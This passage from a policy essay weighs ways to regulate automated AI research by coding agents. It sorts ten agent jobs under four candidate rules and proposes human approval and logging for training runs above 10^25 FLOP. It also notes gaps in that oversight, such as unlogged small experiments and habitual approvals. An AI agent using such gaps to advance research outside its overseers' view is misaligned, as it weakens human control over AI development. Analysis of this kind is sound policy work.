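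The chip-design control is the most useful precedent for a technical parameter, because it applies to what the customer is making. A law could forbid agents from changing the training code for any run above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. A bank would almost never reach that limit. An inspector could compare the agent's logs with the lab's compute records. However, agents could still do the small experiments that lead up to a large run, as they could under a rule that a person must approve each large run.

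The phrase "specially designed" would be less useful. It would exclude Claude Code, a general tool, and might cover a system built only for AI research. But a general agent with a thin scaffold scored at least as well as the purpose-built system FARS, so labs could comply with such a rule by using the general agent.

A customer's purpose is easier to check with a rented coding agent than it was with encryption software sold on disk in the 1990s, when the seller usually couldn't see how the software was used. Anthropic can read what customers ask its models to do, and its classifier for Fable 5 is already a private control based on purpose. Lawmakers could require customers that use a lot of compute to sign a statement of purpose, and reserve closer checks for those whose requests didn't match it. Most software companies could sign without changing anything they do. The statement would mean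 little for open-weight models or for a lab that uses its own models.

A mass-market exemption would free most of what a ban was supposed to restrict, because the agents that sell best are also the ones the labs use. The ban would then cover only unreleased models and perhaps versions customised for one buyer. This would give labs a reason to release models sooner, as would a rule against using unreleased models for research.

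The publication exemption has a similar drawback. It made sense for encryption because officials couldn't recall published code and because judges might have protected it as speech. Neither reason makes a published model safe. People who fear automated AI research would not want the law to reward a company for publishing its best agent. But removing the exemption would restrict publication, which would raise the same constitutional problems as in Bernstein's case.

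### Controls at the border and a ban at home

Export law applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. The encryption rules of the 1990s never stopped an American company from using strong encryption in its own offices. A ban on automated AI research would restrict that kind of domestic use, since its main target would be a developer in California running its own agent on its own chips. The GAO decision describes the current export statute as a power over exports and certain high-risk activities of Americans. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to restrict a lab's ordinary work in the United States.

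Under the encryption rules, showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States or posting it on a website accessible from abroad could count as an export. In 2000 the Bureau let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign staff without a review. Many AI researchers in American labs are foreign citizens, so a strict control on research code could affect who may work on it. But it would not stop a project staffed only by Americans from doing the same research, which makes no sense if the fear is of losing control of the AI system.

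The free-speech problem is also different. A lab that leaves an agent running overnight on its own code isn't communicating ideas to anyone, as Bernstein wanted to do. Judge Nelson's view that code is mostly a tool fits that case better than it fitted Snuffle, and even the majority left room for rules on software that expresses nothing. A ban on running certain agents would therefore be easier to defend than the treaty's limits on research, which could reach teaching and publication. The majority also said that deliberately slowing a science by blocking the flow of its ideas would strike at the heart of the First Amendment. A licensing system for research would be safer with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which the encryption rules lacked. Deadlines would also matter to the labs, because a 90-day wait is a large part of the time a coding model spends at the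 frontier.

Some of the failures of export control would matter less under a domestic ban. Once PGP had left the country, American officials had no power over the people who scanned it, and a single copy was enough to spread it. A domestic regulator would deal with a handful of known companies and could keep going back to them. But a ban on automated AI research would have to define the activity itself, including how much of the work a machine had done. Export officials never had to define cryptographic research, because they only had to recognise a product on its way out of the country.

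## Ten jobs for a coding agent, sorted by each proposed rule

Under a ban on automated AI research, people in very different workplaces would need to know which jobs they may give an agent. This section compares the proposed rules by applying each to the same ten jobs. The sorting below is the author's own analysis, and supporters of each rule might place some jobs differently.

1. A shop has an agent fix the checkout page on its website.
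2. A hospital has it speed up a model that reads scans, without retraining the model.
3. A law firm has it tune an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (pieces of words) from the firm's files.
4. A university student has it reproduce the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.
5. A safety institute has it write an evaluation of whether models admit their mistakes.
6. A cloud company has it speed up kernels for the chips it rents out.
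7. A start-up has it build a pretraining pipeline for a month-long run on 1,000 H100s.
8. A developer has it run small training experiments overnight on eight H100s.
9. A frontier lab has it repair a training cluster of 100,000 H100s.
10. The same lab has it propose a new training method and try it in 500 small tests of about 10²⁰ FLOP each.

In every job a person sets the goal and checks the final result, and the agent works alone in between. The four rules are:

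- By task, as in Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 but applied to everyone: no agent may build pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure, or design AI chips.
- By autonomy, and more strictly than in the companies' own thresholds: no agent may run an experiment on an AI model until a person approves that experiment.
- By place of use, as in the pacing proposals: no frontier lab may use agents in its own AI research, but everyone else may.
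- By training compute, as in MIRI's draft treaty but without its limits on research: nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or an existing one with more than a further 10²³, and any run above 10²² needs approval.

The jobs involve very different amounts of training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the law firm needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

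The experiments in the transformer paper took about the same amount of compute, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). At full speed an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, so twelve hours on eight chips comes to at most 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the start-up's month to at most 2.6 × 10²⁴. The frontier lab's cluster could do the start-up's month of computation in about seven hours.

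In the table, a job counts as forbidden under the compute rule if the training run it serves would break the limit.

| Job | Task | Autonomy | Place of use | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a shop's website | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speed up a hospital's image model | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tune a model for a law firm | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed | Allowed |
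| Reproduce a paper at a university | Doubtful | Doubtful | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an evaluation for a safety institute | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speed up kernels for a cloud company | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Build a start-up's pretraining pipeline | Forbidden | Doubtful | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Run small experiments overnight | Doubtful | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
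| Repair a frontier lab's cluster | Forbidden | Doubtful | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Propose and test a method at that lab | Doubtful | Forbidden | Forbidden | Doubtful |

### The task rule: how small is too small?

Most of the doubtful entries under the task rule depend on whether the rule covers small training jobs. The student, the overnight developer and the frontier lab all have the agent write or edit code that trains a small model from scratch. If that code counts as a pretraining pipeline, the rule forbids a university exercise. If it doesn't, the rule allows the lab to test its new method, because the lab's tests are about as small as the student's.

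It is unclear for another reason whether the rule covers the cloud company's kernels. The rule mentions chip design but not kernels, whereas Anthropic's current list for Fable includes kernels for "certain non-standard chips". If the rule included those too, the company might be allowed to speed up code for Nvidia's chips but not for chips it designed itself.

The law firm's job is allowed here, but Fable 5 might still refuse part of it. Anthropic gave the model a separate classifier for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A firm that asked Fable to write thousands of sample answers to train its own model could trigger that classifier, even if the firm has no plans to compete with Anthropic.

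The start-up's pipeline is the clearest example of a harmless job that the task rule forbids. Its training run would use less than half the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, so the model would probably be well behind those already on sale. But the rule may permit work on faster kernels and new training methods, both of which could advance the frontier. To enforce the rule, an inspector would need to see the agent's requests and the files it opened, including those from inside the labs.

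### The autonomy rule: what counts as an experiment?

Under the autonomy rule, the hospital could not let an agent try twenty faster versions of its scan reader over lunch, and the safety institute would have to approve each trial of its evaluation. The overnight experiments could run only if someone stayed up to approve them.

Two ambiguities explain the doubtful entries. First, it is unclear whether a person can approve a whole list of experiments at once. If so, the student could approve all the experiments described in the transformer paper before starting, and the law firm could do the same if it planned only a few training runs. Second, it is unclear whether testing the software around a model counts as an experiment on the model. This affects the kernels, the start-up's pipeline and the cluster repair, in which an agent might try one setting after another.

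The rule would also conflict with how people increasingly use these products. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. In August, running without step-by-step approval became the default on several plans.

A more lenient rule could begin at Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold, so the rule would currently forbid none of the ten jobs.

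Even the strict version would permit the lab's new method if someone approved all 500 tests. An inspector would need a record of who approved each test, when, and how long they spent on it. IFP suggests that companies report how often people review each type of task or intervene in it, which would help an inspector spot approvals that look too quick or too rare.

### The place-of-use rule: who counts as a frontier lab?

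The place-of-use rule restricts ordinary customers the least. It clearly forbids only the two jobs at the frontier lab, and the only unclear case is the cloud company's job. Google sells cloud computing and also develops Gemini, so a faster kernel for its customers could speed up its own research the same day. The rule would allow the same job at a cloud company with no frontier lab.

The cluster repair is the most harmless job that this rule forbids, since it fixes a machine without improving any model. If the cluster also ran agents for customers, the lab could reasonably call the repair product work. Lawmakers could exempt repairs, but labs would then often label changes to training code as repairs.

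Outside the lab, the rule permits both the start-up's pipeline and the overnight experiments. The start-up might become the next frontier lab, and a frontier lab could buy the experiments' results. An inspector would need logs of agents' work sorted by project, records of compute by use, and a list of the companies the lab owns or pays for research.

### The compute rule: what fits under the cap?

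The compute rule has the simplest record to check. An inspector would compare the declared size of each run with the time the chips spent on it.

The rule forbids the start-up's run, which is about two and a half times the cap, even if the resulting model would be harmless. Any training on the lab's cluster would reach the cap within hours, so the repair is useful only if the lab uses the cluster to run existing models.

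*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves it unclear whether the lab needs approval to test its new method, because the agreement's definition of a training run includes large searches over a model's settings as well as single runs. If the lab's 500 tests are separate runs, each is far below the 10²² FLOP at which approval is required. If they form one search, they total 5 × 10²² FLOP and the lab must apply first.

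Research that fits under the cap can matter a great deal. Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, listed 36 improvements to pretraining used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. About half could have been done with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half could have been done on hardware no faster than eight H100s, which is what the overnight developer has. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no full training run to confirm the result.

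These estimates leave out failed attempts and many later tests on larger models, so the improvements took more compute than the estimates show. Excluding improvements that took almost no compute, the amount used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap near that level might slow research. But researchers with less compute would probably look for ideas that need less of it. His results help explain why MIRI would not rely on a cap alone.

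### A combined rule

None of the four rules spares all the harmless jobs and stops both of the frontier lab's. A combined rule could drop the aim of stopping the lab and concentrate on supervising its largest runs:

No agent may start or change a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP until a named person approves it. The developer must also log all agents' work on that run. Other coding is unrestricted.

The start-up's run would reach about a quarter of the threshold. Its 1,000 chips would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the full threshold. A three-month run on the frontier lab's cluster would be about 77 times the threshold. The rule should count all the training a model has received, so that a lab can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones.

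Eight of the ten jobs would need neither approval nor logging. The repair would need both. The lab could test its new method freely but would need approval to use it in a large run.

The approvals should cover a few important decisions, not every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and manual review "can become habitual". Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. But someone who approves almost everything may not notice the one request they should refuse. Anthropic says auto mode, which asks for approval less often, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, and its customers' ordinary coding may be a poor guide to frontier training.

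An engineer could approve a range of settings and a time limit for the cluster repair, then let the agent work through the settings. The engineer should have to read the new training method's test results and explain why the method belongs in the large run.

### What the combined rule gets wrong

The main gap is the lab's new method, which an agent could choose and test 500 times before anyone had to approve or log anything. Requiring frontier labs to log their small experiments too would make this work visible, but it would bring back the question of which companies count as frontier labs.

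The overnight experiments and the cloud company's kernels create similar gaps. A lab could buy the results or install the faster kernels, and the person approving the change might see only a new version number. But the rule is too strict about the repair, which needs the same kind of approval as a change to how the model learns.

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but its training run was also too small for the rule to cover. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover runs of that size, but it would cover the start-up's run too.

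The threshold would in any case have to fall over time to keep covering equally capable models. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in required compute, which is at the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest is sixtyfold. Within a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²³. At the lower figure, the start-up's chips would reach the threshold in about two days, and the rule would begin to affect many companies that are far from the frontier.

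### How much of the commercial frontier it would affect

At the original threshold, the combined rule would not restrict the sale or ordinary use of coding agents. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi K3.1 Pro could stay on the market with no new classifier, and a bank could leave an agent running all weekend. This would matter well beyond software companies. Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks with Claude Code at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

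There is no direct estimate of how many customers the rule would affect. For comparison, Anthropic expected the original restriction on Fable 5 to fall mostly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The combined rule would probably affect fewer organisations, because it depends on the size of the run, and few customers train models that large.

But nearly every new frontier model would come from a run that the rule covers, so customers might wait slightly longer for the next one. Suppose a three-month run needs 40 approvals and each stops the run for three hours. The total delay would be 120 hours, or five days, which adds between 5% and 6% to the length of the run. A lab could keep training while it considered most changes, so the real delay might be shorter.

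Enforcement would also be manageable, because inspectors would deal with only a few companies. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of them placed inside frontier labs, where they could read the logs and question whoever approved a run. IFP also wants any early policy to have little downside if the risks of automated research turn out to be small. The combined rule would probably meet that test, mainly because it would do little to slow the research.
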